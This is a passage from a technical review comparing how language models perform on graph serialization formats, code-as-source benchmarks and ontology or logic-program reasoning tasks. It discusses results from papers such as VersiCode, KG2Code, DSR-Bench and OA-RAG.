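JSON did three to five points better than the list of edges on both counting tasks, probably because its entries are easier to count. For example, if the question is how many diplomatic relations South Korea has, JSON puts all the partners in one bracketed list under "diplomatic relation", and the model only has to count the entries. The list of edges also keeps these triples together, because Markowitz and colleagues sorted it by subject and relation. But nothing marks where the relevant lines begin and end, and every line repeats the subject and relation, which the model doesn't need for counting.

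Repeated names help when the task is to find the most connected country. In a list of edges, a country's name appears once for each of its links, so the most connected country is also the most frequent name. In JSON, a country with thirty outgoing links may appear only once, as a heading. The list of edges scored 0.144 on this task and JSON 0.123, a difference of about 15 answers out of 700. That alone would be weak evidence, but the gap was wider when Markowitz and colleagues repeated the questions with invented country names (0.190 against 0.141).

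Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not fit this explanation. It found the most connected node 59% of the time with Turtle and 37% of the time with the list of edges. No other model got above 21% in any format on the original questions.

Grouping by subject also makes the direction of links matter, because an entity's outgoing links are listed together while its incoming links are scattered through the text. In every format, the models were better at finding the entity with the most outgoing links than the one with the most incoming links. Even with grouping, their accuracy fell as the number to be counted grew. When counting by relation, they were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was one and more than half the time up to four, but only about 10% of the time for larger numbers.

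Turtle and JSON-LD outscored the other formats only on the shortest-path task. Most of this lead comes from Amazon's Nova Pro, which scored 0.50 with Turtle and 0.15 with the list of edges. Some other models lost credit because they wrote out their reasoning instead of giving only the path. Under more flexible scoring, Llama 3.3 70B also did very well with Turtle and JSON-LD, so these formats may have a real advantage for finding paths. Markowitz and colleagues do not explain what that advantage might be.

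### Why the best format depends on the model

The averages also combine models that reacted very differently to the formats. These are the scores over all five tasks:

| Model | List of edges | JSON | YAML | Turtle | JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.444 |
| Nova Pro | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.434 | 0.326 | 0.290 |
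| GPT-4o-mini | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Nova Lite | 0.412 | 0.428 | 0.400 | 0.344 | 0.324 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.406 | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.348 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.178 | 0.184 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 17 points lower when the graph was in JSON-LD instead of JSON, while Nova Pro lost almost nothing. The two models are nearly equal with JSON, but a test that used only JSON-LD would make Nova Pro look far better.

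Markowitz and colleagues also name a best format for each model, and four of the five formats are best for at least one model. Many of the leads are too small to rely on, because each score in the table is based on 500 answers and chance could easily produce a difference of one or two points. For example, the paper lists JSON-LD as the best format for Nova Pro, but JSON is slightly ahead unless the questions with invented names are counted along with the original ones.

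*Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of models, 41 released up to April 2025, but compares only Turtle and JSON-LD. Over all tasks, eight models did significantly better with Turtle, eight with JSON-LD, and 25 showed no clear difference. (The text gives seven for Turtle, but the table lists eight.) With 41 separate tests at the 95% level, about two such preferences could appear by chance.

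A model may perform about equally with JSON-LD and Turtle because it handles both formats well, like Gemini 1.5 Pro, or because it fails with both, like the tiny Qwen2 0.5B. Meyer and colleagues noticed that Llama models tended to do better with JSON-LD and Qwen models with Turtle. They suspect this depends on how much of each format was in the training data, but they could not check because the developers have not published all of that data.

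Here too, the better format depended on the task. Models generally did better with Turtle when they had to read an answer from a small graph about an organisation. This graph had readable identifiers, so codes cannot explain the difference. JSON-LD was better for finding the person with the most incoming links. Meyer and colleagues suggest that JSON's bracketed lists make counting easier, but this is not entirely convincing because those lists group outgoing links.

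### Codes in place of names

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested seven formats on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 125 questions about Wikidata come from two existing benchmarks. Most prompts had 50 triples, made up of the answer path and distractors.

Besides Turtle and JSON-LD, the formats were:

- "prose", which only runs the parts of each triple together, as in "Sungkyunkwan University location Suwon"
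- a table with columns for subject, relation and object
- N-Triples, an RDF format with one complete triple per line
- Cypher, a language for graph databases
- RDF/XML, an older RDF format that uses markup tags

Five of the formats scored almost the same, with an average F1 between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495. Prompt length does not explain the gap, because N-Triples had by far the longest prompts, averaging 2,383 tokens, and was still in the top group. Prose needed only 644 tokens.

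Canedo attributes the gap to the names of relations. JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave each relation only as a Wikidata code, such as P166 for "award received". Canedo says the other five formats included readable names. A model asked which award someone received would have to recall or infer the meaning of P166 to find the right triple in JSON-LD. On one-hop questions, the best and worst of the seven formats scored 0.234 apart, but the five with readable names scored within 0.021 of each other.

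The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because no format appeared both with and without readable names. Canedo proposes an experiment that would add names to JSON-LD and RDF/XML and replace the names in prose and Cypher with codes. If the explanation is right, scores should depend on whether the names are readable, not on the syntax.

The printed Turtle example shows relations only as codes, as the RDF/XML example does, although Canedo counts Turtle among the formats with readable names. Turtle had the highest score of any format. The full prompts may have defined the codes elsewhere, but if they looked like the example, missing names cannot fully explain the differences in score.

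The difference between formats shrank from 0.234 on one-hop questions to 0.036 on three-hop questions. The change of benchmark and the incomplete prompts are at least as likely to explain this as the extra reasoning required. All the one-hop questions come from one benchmark and all the three-hop questions from the other. The three-hop questions were also much harder, with an average F1 of 0.311 against 0.823, and many of their prompts did not contain the full answer. A better format cannot supply a missing answer, so the scores have less room to differ.

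Stronger models were less sensitive to the format. The best and worst formats were 0.062 apart for the three frontier models and 0.160 apart for the three mid-tier ones.

Format can also affect the scoring. The prompts required models to quote the triples they had used, and Canedo's program checked these quotations against the graph. Models given Cypher quoted triples in Cypher's own notation, which the program did not at first recognise, and Cypher had the lowest score for quotation accuracy, 0.686. After Canedo corrected this, the score rose to 0.839.

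### The order of the triples

A designer also has to choose the order of the triples. Canedo compared putting the answer path's triples together at the start of the prompt with putting all the triples in random order. Over 3,000 answers, the average difference in F1 was only 0.006. Some formats regroup triples by subject, which partly undoes the chosen order. Prose keeps the order, and with prose the difference was 0.003 in the opposite direction. Another test, with 200 triples, also found no effect.

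In *Lost in Serialization* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues found that order had a larger effect. They tested two small Qwen models, two G1 models (versions of Qwen with extra training on graph problems) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B on 49 tasks from graph theory, such as finding shortest paths. The graphs were plain, with numbered nodes (points) and usually one kind of link. The team separately changed the node numbering, the structure of the description and the syntax.

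Shuffling a sorted list of edges lowered accuracy, most of all for the G1 models. In a sorted list, a node's edges are mostly next to each other, but after shuffling, the model has to search the whole list to find a node's neighbours. Shuffling an adjacency list, which gives each node followed by all its neighbours, lowered accuracy much less because the neighbours stay together.

This is compatible with Canedo's result. Canedo's questions usually depend on a few triples, which a strong model can find anywhere in a short prompt, whereas many graph algorithms look up neighbours repeatedly. Herbst and colleagues also saw the largest losses in small, specialised models, which Canedo did not test.

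The extra training had taught the G1 models some shortcuts. One task is to divide the nodes into two groups. In the training benchmark, the nodes in each correct group always had consecutive numbers, such as 1 to 8 and 9 to 15. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes, this pattern disappeared and accuracy fell. A knowledge graph test could have the same weakness if, for example, the answer path always came first.

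To test the effect of syntax, Herbst and colleagues wrote the same list of edges as plain text, as JSON and as code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 88% with every version except PyG. Scores on a task typically varied across the four versions by 3.5 points for gpt-oss-120B and 10.5 points for the larger G1 model, although PyG accounts for much of the 10.5 points.

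### Sensitivity and the strength of the model

*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of describing plain graphs: ordinary sentences, an indented template, an adjacency list and an adjacency matrix (a grid with a row and a column for every node). Its benchmark covers 24 classical graph problems, which the models had to solve without running code. The paper dates from September 2026, but the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

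| Model | Sentences (%) | Template (%) | Matrix (%) | Adjacency list (%) | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
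| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 2.8 |

Sensitivity to format was greatest among models of middling strength and peaked at 9.2 points for QwQ-32B. This makes sense, because weak models fail most problems and strong models solve most of them, whatever the format. But Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o are also of middling strength, and their gaps were only about four points. Chance may explain much of the roughly two-point gaps for the weakest and strongest models.

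Formats with a small overall gap can still differ widely on particular tasks. On sparse graphs, which have few links, the models' average accuracy at judging whether two nodes are connected ranged from 60.5% to 89.1%, depending on the format. Matrices tended to work best for dense graphs, sentences for sparse graphs and the indented template for trees, which are connected graphs without loops. Adjacency lists were best for following paths. Giving all four descriptions at once did not help. GPT-4o scored 40.3% that way, compared with 47.6% using the adjacency list alone.

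Xu and colleagues then trained a small program to choose a format for each problem. This program alone raised Phi-4's accuracy on the easier problems from 53.5% to 62.1%. Choosing formats this way is useful in a product, but it complicates a test because the score then depends partly on how well the program chooses.

### Recent scores on large graphs

Graph size still matters for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tested them on nine tasks and found that accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. Xu and colleagues report accuracy below 50% for graphs of more than 120 nodes.

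Graphwalks uses much longer prompts. According to the database company Chroma, the model receives a graph whose nodes are named with hexadecimal strings and has to carry out a breadth-first search, finding every node one link away from a starting point, then every node two links away, and so on. Because the names are meaningless, the model can't rely on memory or on clues in the names.

In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* listed 11 models on prompts under 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 was first with 94.0%, and the average was 66.2%. For longer prompts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* listed seven models, led by these three in May 2026:

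| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 |

The two lists rank different sets of models, so the difference between 94.0% and 80.0% does not measure the effect of length. All these scores predate newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The scores show that by May 2026 the best model could follow links through very long prompts fairly well, though others released around the same time were far behind. Neither list compares serializations, so the scores don't show how much the format still matters for models this strong.

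## Using code as the source

"Code" can mean three things in these tests. It can be the knowledge a model has to read, such as a company's billing software. It can be a notation for facts unrelated to software, like the Python version of the facts about *The Brindle Atlas*. It can also be the answer, when the model has to write a program. A benchmark may report a score for "code" in any of these cases, although they call for different skills.

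It also matters whether anything runs the code. If a model answers the question about the publisher's city by writing `atlas.publisher.city`, an interpreter (the program that runs Python code) can follow both hops. Without an interpreter, the model has to follow them itself.

### Library versions and VersiCode

A new version of a software library, a package of ready-made functions, may add, rename or drop a function, so code that works with one version can fail with the next. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can distinguish between versions. It covers more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 versions from 2015 to 2023. Each record consists of a library, a version, a description of what some code does, and the code itself. The code comes from the libraries' own source, from software that accompanies research papers, and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer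 site for programmers.

Wu and colleagues compared the source code of consecutive versions to tag the lifetime of each function. For example, a mapping library might introduce the function `load_map` in version 1.2, and version 2.0 might be the last in which it works. Code that uses `load_map` would get the tag "addition" for version 1.2, "deprecation" for version 2.0 and "general" for the versions in between. Most models did worse on code tagged "general". Wu and colleagues suggest this is because documentation and online discussion concentrate on functions that are new or about to disappear.

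VersiCode has two tasks. In version-specific completion, the model receives the library, version and description, and fills a gap in the code that can be a single name, a line or a block of lines. In version-aware migration, the model receives working code for one version and rewrites it for a newer or older one. Migration gives the model more context, but the original code doesn't show what differs between the versions, so a model that has no information about the target version can only guess.

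GPT-4o's completion results show which parts of the prompt helped. The model could not run anything, but Wu and colleagues ran its finished code against tests, using the right version of each library. These are the percentages that passed:

| Prompt includes | Gap of one name | Gap of one line | Gap of several lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import statements and version | 71.2 | 51.8 | 22.6 |
| Import statements only | 71.0 | 51.1 | 24.8 |
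| Version only | 52.8 | 35.7 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 49.7 | 35.2 | 5.6 |

Import statements, which list the parts of a library that a program uses, raised the score by 15 to 21 points. Naming the version changed the score by about three points at most, and lowered it in one case.

### What OneEval's code items test

The prompt that Chen and colleagues print for OneEval contains a library's name and version, `accelerate==0.20.0`, and a description of the code to write, but no import statements. The library is for running programs on several processors. The code should split a list between two processes and print each one's share, then do it again with padding to make the shares equal. The reference answer imports `PartialState` and calls `split_between_processes` with `apply_padding=True`, but none of these names appears in the prompt. The prompt's worked example uses a different library, so it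 only demonstrates the format.

Chen and colleagues define a code source as a collection of source code, function definitions, documentation and similar material. The printed prompt contains none of these for `accelerate`, so the source is empty and the item tests the model's recall of the library. If the other 738 items are like this one, OneEval's code score is weak evidence of how well models read code.

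The scores are also hard to interpret as a ranking of library knowledge. GLM4-9B, a small model, scored 58.5, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18.2. Some models may have lost credit for formatting, since they were told to return only code, between two markers.

Testing models' recall of libraries is still useful. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that a coding assistant looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, so it may never check a function it recalls incorrectly. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, without tools on 29 versions of the libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even the strongest models did worse on functions that had changed between versions than on those that had not.

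In one task from Cipollone and colleagues, the model has to supply a missing function call in real code. Telling the model the library's version did not measurably improve accuracy, as in VersiCode. Adding a description from the library's documentation, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models can use relevant information when it is explicit. But the missing name was the answer, so the model still had to recall it. The gain shows that a clearer description of the task helps, but not that a model can learn an unfamiliar function from its documentation.

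To test that, a designer needs tasks that a model cannot solve from memory alone. *VersionExec*, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), comes closer to providing them. For each task, its designers set up one environment with older library versions and one with newer ones. They had GPT-5.4 write a solution without any supporting material and dropped the task if the solution worked in both environments. They also score answers by running them, so a plausible function name is not enough. However, the filter only removes tasks that GPT-5.4 could solve this way, and a later model may have memorized more.

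### Giving the model a repository

Other recent benchmarks do supply code, usually as a repository (the files that make up a software project). *RepoProbe* (2026) defines its task with essentially the same formula as OneEval, with a repository as the source. The model answers with a prose explanation, which is graded against a weighted checklist.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. Its 528 main questions cover what a component does, where a feature is, how it works and why it works that way. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 explored the code and wrote an answer. A language model then removed any claims that only the documentation could support, and the agent wrote a question to fit the answer.

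Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, answered every question under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model could use |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question only |
| Code-only | The repository without comments, built-in descriptions or documentation files |
| Documented | The full repository |

Access to the code raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Documentation changed the score by less than 0.01 on these questions, as intended. On a separate set of 100 questions based on the documentation, access to documentation added 0.071.

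The gain of 0.23 probably overstates how much the models learned from reading the code. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the final score is the total divided by 15. Specificity means naming particular files and functions, which is hard without the repository and almost automatic with it. Every model averaged at least 4.78 for specificity when it had access. A two-point rise in specificity alone would add 0.13 to the score. The change in accuracy would be a better measure of what the models learned.

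Zhang and colleagues also did not put the code in the prompt. The models had up to 60 turns to list folders, search the code and open files with tools, but they could not run the code. The score therefore depends on both finding the right file and understanding it. A supplied-source test could use the same questions and put the relevant files in the prompt.

The closed-book condition is important because models already know popular software well. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that models often answered questions about repositories by repeating Stack Overflow answers. On a question about WireMock, a tool for simulating web services, the response followed the accepted answer almost word for word. Accuracy fell substantially when models were prompted to ignore what they already knew. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) uses two libraries first released in 2024, which were largely absent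 from the training data of the models tested. This protection weakens as new models are trained on more recent code.

### Writing a graph as a program

Code can also be a way of serializing a knowledge graph. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Code*, a different team from the one behind VersiCode, turn a graph into a Python program that uses the graph library NetworkX. The model receives this program together with a question and the start of an unfinished function. For the question about the publisher's city, the input could look like this:

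```python
import networkx as nx

graph = nx.MultiDiGraph()
graph.add_node("The Brindle Atlas")
graph.add_node("Quillmere Press")
graph.add_node("Varnholt")
graph.add_node("Novel")
graph.add_node("Book")
graph.add_edge("The Brindle Atlas", "Novel", relation="instance of")
graph.add_edge("The Brindle Atlas", "Quillmere Press", relation="publisher")
graph.add_edge("Quillmere Press", "Varnholt", relation="city")
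graph.add_edge("Novel", "Book", relation="subclass of")

question = "In which city does the book's publisher have its offices?"

def KGQA(question, graph):
```

The content is the same as in the list of triples. Unlike `class Novel(Book)` in the earlier Python version, "subclass of" is only a label here and does not create inheritance.

The model then completes the function, alternating between comments and code:

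```python
    # Start from the book
    book = "The Brindle Atlas"

    # Find its publisher
    publishers = []
    for subject, obj, data in graph.edges(data=True):
        if subject == book and data["relation"] == "publisher":
            publishers.append(obj)
    # publishers: ["Quillmere Press"]

    # Find the publisher's city
    cities = []
    for subject, obj, data in graph.edges(data=True):
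        if subject in publishers and data["relation"] == "city":
            cities.append(obj)
    # cities: ["Varnholt"]

    return cities
```

This produces two answers. An interpreter runs the program and returns a "hard" answer. The last comment contains a "soft" answer, which the model wrote before the program ran, so the model had to work out "Varnholt" by reading the graph. The two can differ. If the model had written "located in" instead of "city" in the second loop, the program would return an empty list, but the comment could still be right. Wu and colleagues use the hard answer when there is one and the soft answer otherwise.

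The researchers tested the method on WikiWebQuestions and LC-QuAD 2.0, two sets of questions about Wikidata, with up to 100 triples per question. For the main comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on their own collection of more than 200,000 examples. They trained a second copy on the same material with the triples and reasoning written as text.

| Format and source of the answer | WikiWebQuestions F1 | WikiWebQuestions exact match | LC-QuAD 2.0 F1 | LC-QuAD 2.0 exact match |
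|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples as text | 72.4 | 61.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Code, soft answers only | 75.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| Code, hard answers only | 73.8 | 60.5 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| Code, both combined | 78.3 | 64.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the higher combined scores partly to the code format, which they argue preserves the structure of the graph better than text. The table gives little support for this. When the answer came from the comments, code scored three points higher than text on one of the four measures and almost the same on the other three. The combined method did better on all four, so most of the benefit seems to come from running the program when possible.

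Hard answers did poorly alone because about 10% of programs on WikiWebQuestions and 18% on LC-QuAD 2.0 returned nothing. When a program did run, its answer was usually better than the one in the comment. The advantage was clearest for questions with several answers, where a model writing a comment may leave some out but a loop collects every match.

GPT-5-Mini also scored about seven F1 points higher with KG2Code than with a plain list of triples on both sets. The model had no extra training, but the KG2Code prompt included three worked examples and an interpreter again ran the programs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the format either.

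### Writing programs to get the answer

An earlier paper, *CodeGraph* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also left the computation to an interpreter. It gave models text descriptions of graphs with 5 to 20 nodes and had them write Python programs to answer simple questions, such as how many edges a graph has. The model first had to copy the graph into Python lists, a step that KG2Code removes by supplying the graph as code.

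GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 63.3% without code to 96.1% with it. Its accuracy at counting edges rose from 34.1% to 92.7%. How the graph was described also mattered much less with code. For listing a node's neighbours, the gap between the best and worst of six descriptions shrank from 50.2 points to 3.8.

GPT-3.5 Turbo made these gains with a prompt that included a worked example, in which a Python function solved the same task for another graph. The model could reuse the function, so it mainly had to transcribe the new graph correctly, which is part of reading a source. The interpreter did the counting, so the gains do not mean that the model had become much better at reasoning about graphs.

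*CRAFTQA* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. The model receives only a schema, an outline of how a table or graph is organised, and writes a program that an interpreter runs on the full data. As with SPARQL queries, this tests how well the model writes a query rather than how well it reads the facts.

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without an interpreter on the same kinds of problem. Its benchmark, DSR-Bench, has 4,140 problems about data structures, which are standard ways of organising data in a program. In one simple problem, the model starts with an empty queue, adds 49 and then 85, removes the item at the front, and has to say what remains. The prompts explain the rules, so the model doesn't need to recall them.

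For the comparison, He and colleagues tested six models on seven data structures in four modes. These are the averages over the six models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Mode | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.51 |
| Model may write code but cannot run it | 0.52 |
| Model must write code but cannot run it | 0.51 |
| Model writes code and an interpreter runs it | 0.73 |

Writing code made almost no difference when the model had to work out the result itself. He and colleagues conclude that models cannot reason over code they have generated, even when the code is good. This fits three of the models well, because their scores rose by at least 0.30 with an interpreter, so their programs often worked, but they gained nothing from trying to trace them. Two others scored only 0.44 and 0.57 even with the interpreter, which suggests that many of their programs were wrong, so their results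 are weaker evidence about tracing.

A model also has to trace a program when a test supplies code and asks for its result. DSR-Bench does not test this directly, because each model wrote its own program and may have made mistakes in it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tracing. A direct test would give every model the same correct program and ask what the program returns, with no interpreter available.

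An interpreter also cannot correct mistakes in reading the text. In one set of problems, He and colleagues described a graph as a story about travel between planets. Some models wrote programs that looked for a fixed phrase, such as "A tunnel links A and B", and added a link for each match. These programs missed sentences like "Couriers frequently travel the tunnel connecting A to B", so the interpreter searched correctly but on a graph with missing links.

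## Using ontologies and logical rules as the source

A list of triples contains only explicitly stated facts. An ontology also contains general rules about classes, and a model may have to use these rules to derive facts that the prompt doesn't state. Logic programs also combine facts with rules, but they treat missing information differently, so the right answer to the same question can differ.

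### What an ontology adds to a list of facts

The OWL version of the facts about *The Brindle Atlas* already had one rule, that every novel is a book. Suppose it also had these axioms:

```
SubClassOf(Book ObjectSomeValuesFrom(publisher Firm))
SubClassOf(Firm Organisation)
ClassAssertion(Novel TheSaltLedger)
```

The first axiom is a restriction on a relation: every book has at least one publisher that is a firm. The second extends the class hierarchy. The third introduces another novel, *The Salt Ledger*, without naming its publisher. Even so, something follows about that publisher:

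1. *The Salt Ledger* is a novel, and every novel is a book, so it is a book.
2. Every book has at least one publisher that is a firm, so *The Salt Ledger* has one.
3. Every firm is an organisation, so this publisher is an organisation.

A list of triples would not link *The Salt Ledger* to any publisher. The ontology implies that a publisher exists but does not specify which one. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of axioms, can derive that the publisher exists.

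The axioms give Quillmere Press as a publisher of *The Brindle Atlas* and require the book to have at least one publisher that is a firm. It does not follow that Quillmere Press is a firm, because a second publisher could satisfy the restriction. Many people would miss this, and a model could easily miss it too.

People who write ontologies also make such mistakes. Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues, in *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, give the example of the rule that every famous actor plays a main character. Writing this as an equivalence also implies that every actor who plays a main character is famous. In a supplied-source test, the grounded answer must follow the axioms as written, even when their author meant something else. Tsaneva's team tested four models on finding such errors in student-built ontologies. The best, DeepSeek V3, had an F1 score of only 65.7% for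 detecting them.

### Unknown or false

Under OWL's open-world assumption, a statement is unknown unless the axioms prove or contradict it, as in the earlier example of Ostrel House. The assumption suits fields such as medicine, where no ontology is complete.

A logic program can draw conclusions from the absence of a fact. It consists of facts and if-then rules, such as this one:

```
-publisher(B, F) :- book(B), firm(F), not publisher(B, F).
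```

In this notation, `:-` means "if", `not` means that the program cannot derive something, and the minus sign means that something is explicitly false. The rule therefore means that if B is a book, F is a firm, and the program cannot derive that F published B, then F did not publish B.

Suppose that each source lists Quillmere Press as the book's publisher and Ostrel House as a firm. The right answer to "Did Ostrel House publish *The Brindle Atlas*?" then depends on the conventions:

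| Source | Right answer |
|---|---|
| OWL axioms | Unknown |
| Logic program, if whatever it cannot derive counts as false | False |
| Logic program, if only explicit negation counts as false | Unknown |
| Logic program with the rule above | False |

A designer who turns an ontology into true-or-false questions has to tell the model which convention applies. Otherwise, a model may read the source correctly, answer "false", and lose credit because it guessed the wrong convention.

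*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) labels a statement about a logic program true if the program derives it, false if the program derives its explicit negation, and unknown otherwise. The 14 models tested answered "unknown" 47.2% of the time, although it was correct for only 26.6% of the items. They rarely confused true with false. A test with only those two labels would have hidden the models' overuse of "unknown".

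### Making questions with a reasoner

Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, generate questions from three large ontologies: the Gene Ontology, FoodOn (which covers food) and SNOMED CT (a clinical vocabulary). They start from class statements of this form:

O ⊨ A ⊑ ∃r.B

This means that from the ontology O it follows that every A has the relation r to at least one B. An example is "every book has a publisher that is a firm". Hiding one part at a time gives three questions:

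| Hidden part | Question | Correct options |
|---|---|---|
| A | Which things have a publisher that is a firm? | Book, novel |
| r | How is every book related to some firm? | Publisher |
| B | Every book has a publisher that is a what? | Firm, organisation |

The class hierarchy can give a question several correct options. For example, whatever holds for every book also holds for every novel, and a publisher that is a firm is also an organisation. The program picks one to three correct options from the hidden class and its close relatives in the hierarchy, then adds incorrect options, mostly neighbouring classes, for a total of up to six. When the relation is hidden, the question has one correct option and five others drawn at random from the ontology's relations. A reasoner then checks every option, and the program replaces any that are mislabelled.

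In one item from the Gene Ontology, the model has to say what "mesoderm formation" is part of. The correct options are "mesoderm morphogenesis", which an axiom states, and "tissue morphogenesis", which follows from the hierarchy. The model has to choose the options "that this ontology supports", not those that are merely plausible. This wording avoids the problem of unknown truth values, because an option that the ontology leaves open is just as wrong as one that it contradicts.

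The reasoner makes the answer key very reliable, but the questions need only short derivations, because each starting statement is one part of an axiom someone wrote and the correct options are at most two levels away in the hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues also wrote open questions, which ask for classes that meet two to four conditions at once. An answer counts as correct if it names at least one class and every class it names is right. The full set has 900 multiple-choice and 600 open questions.

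OA-RAG itself is a system in which the model sends queries to the ontology and a reasoner answers them. Yang and colleagues compared it with other methods, and then moved the restrictions out of the axioms and into the written definition of each class. A reasoner cannot use the definitions, but a model can read them. They repeated the test on the 1,477 questions that were still answerable. These are the results for the small model Qwen3.5-9B:

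| What the model could use | Multiple choice (%) | Open (%) | Multiple choice, restrictions in prose (%) | Open, restrictions in prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 56.4 | 8.3 | 56.7 | 8.6 |
| The question only, reasoning step by step | 61.1 | 12.7 | 61.4 | 13.0 |
| Extracts from the ontology in the prompt | 68.7 | 18.2 | 69.1 | 20.1 |
| Repeated text searches of the ontology | 69.2 | 31.5 | 65.3 | 32.9 |
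| OA-RAG | 79.9 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 23.2 |

OA-RAG's lead on the original open questions comes largely from the reasoner, which can check several conditions in one query. When the restrictions were written in prose, OA-RAG's score fell from 62.0% to 23.2%.

The row for extracts in the prompt comes closest to testing the model on a supplied source. A search selected five class records and five axioms, which were included in the prompt as text. Moving the restrictions into prose changed these scores by less than two points, which suggests that formal notation was not the main obstacle for this model, although the records already presented the restrictions in a simple, readable form. The records also listed the parents and children that a reasoner had inferred for each class, so part of the derivation was already done. The low score on open questions may reflect poor search results as much as poor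 reading by the model.

Qwen also correctly answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions without a source, while random guessing would get about 12% right. The model may have learned parts of these ontologies in training or used clues in the names, such as the word shared by "mesoderm formation" and "mesoderm morphogenesis".

A small ontology can fit in the prompt whole. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues tested this with the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and about 800 axioms. They wrote 51 usable questions on topics such as class membership and which toppings exclude each other. Qwen2.5-72B scored 45.7 without the ontology, 60.3 with it in RDF/XML, and 50.4 with it in OWL's functional syntax, the notation used above. Llama 3.3 70B scored 46.4 without the ontology, 55.2 with RDF/XML, and 39.7 with functional syntax.

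These scores measure how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer, as computed by a model that turns text into lists of numbers, and are not percentages of correct answers. A wrong answer can score well if its wording is similar, so a change of ten points is hard to interpret. The reference answers are also less reliable than those in OA-RAG. Two people answered each question, and their answers agreed 76% of the time, as graded by GPT-4o. A reasoner could have settled many of the disagreements.

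### Rules with exceptions

In OWL, adding an axiom never cancels an earlier conclusion. Everyday rules often work differently. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that it can fly, and will drop the assumption on hearing that it is injured. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming that can express such rules. Chen and colleagues explain it in OneEval with two rules about Tweety:

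```
canFly(A) :- bird(A), not abnormal(A).
abnormal(A) :- injured(A), not slightlyInjured(A).
```

A bird can fly unless the program can derive that it is abnormal. An injured animal is abnormal unless the program can derive that the injury is slight. The conclusion changes as facts arrive:

1. **Tweety is a bird.** Nothing makes it abnormal, so the first rule applies and Tweety can fly.
2. **Tweety is injured.** Nothing shows that the injury is slight, so the second rule makes Tweety abnormal. This blocks the first rule, and the program can no longer derive that Tweety can fly.
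3. **The injury is slight.** This blocks the second rule. Tweety is no longer abnormal, so the first rule applies again and Tweety can fly.

After the second step, the program no longer derives that Tweety can fly, but it doesn't derive that Tweety cannot fly either. With three labels, the right answer at that point would be "unknown".

An answer set is a full set of conclusions that the program supports. Chen and colleagues' explanation requires only that the set contain all the facts and respect every rule, which is not enough. At the first step, the set {bird, abnormal} meets both conditions because calling Tweety abnormal blocks the rule about flying, but nothing in the program supports calling Tweety abnormal.

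The full definition, which Ren and colleagues give, rules this out with a test:

1. Choose a candidate set S.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not x` where x is in S.
3. Remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
4. Check that S satisfies the simplified program and that no smaller part of S would also satisfy it.

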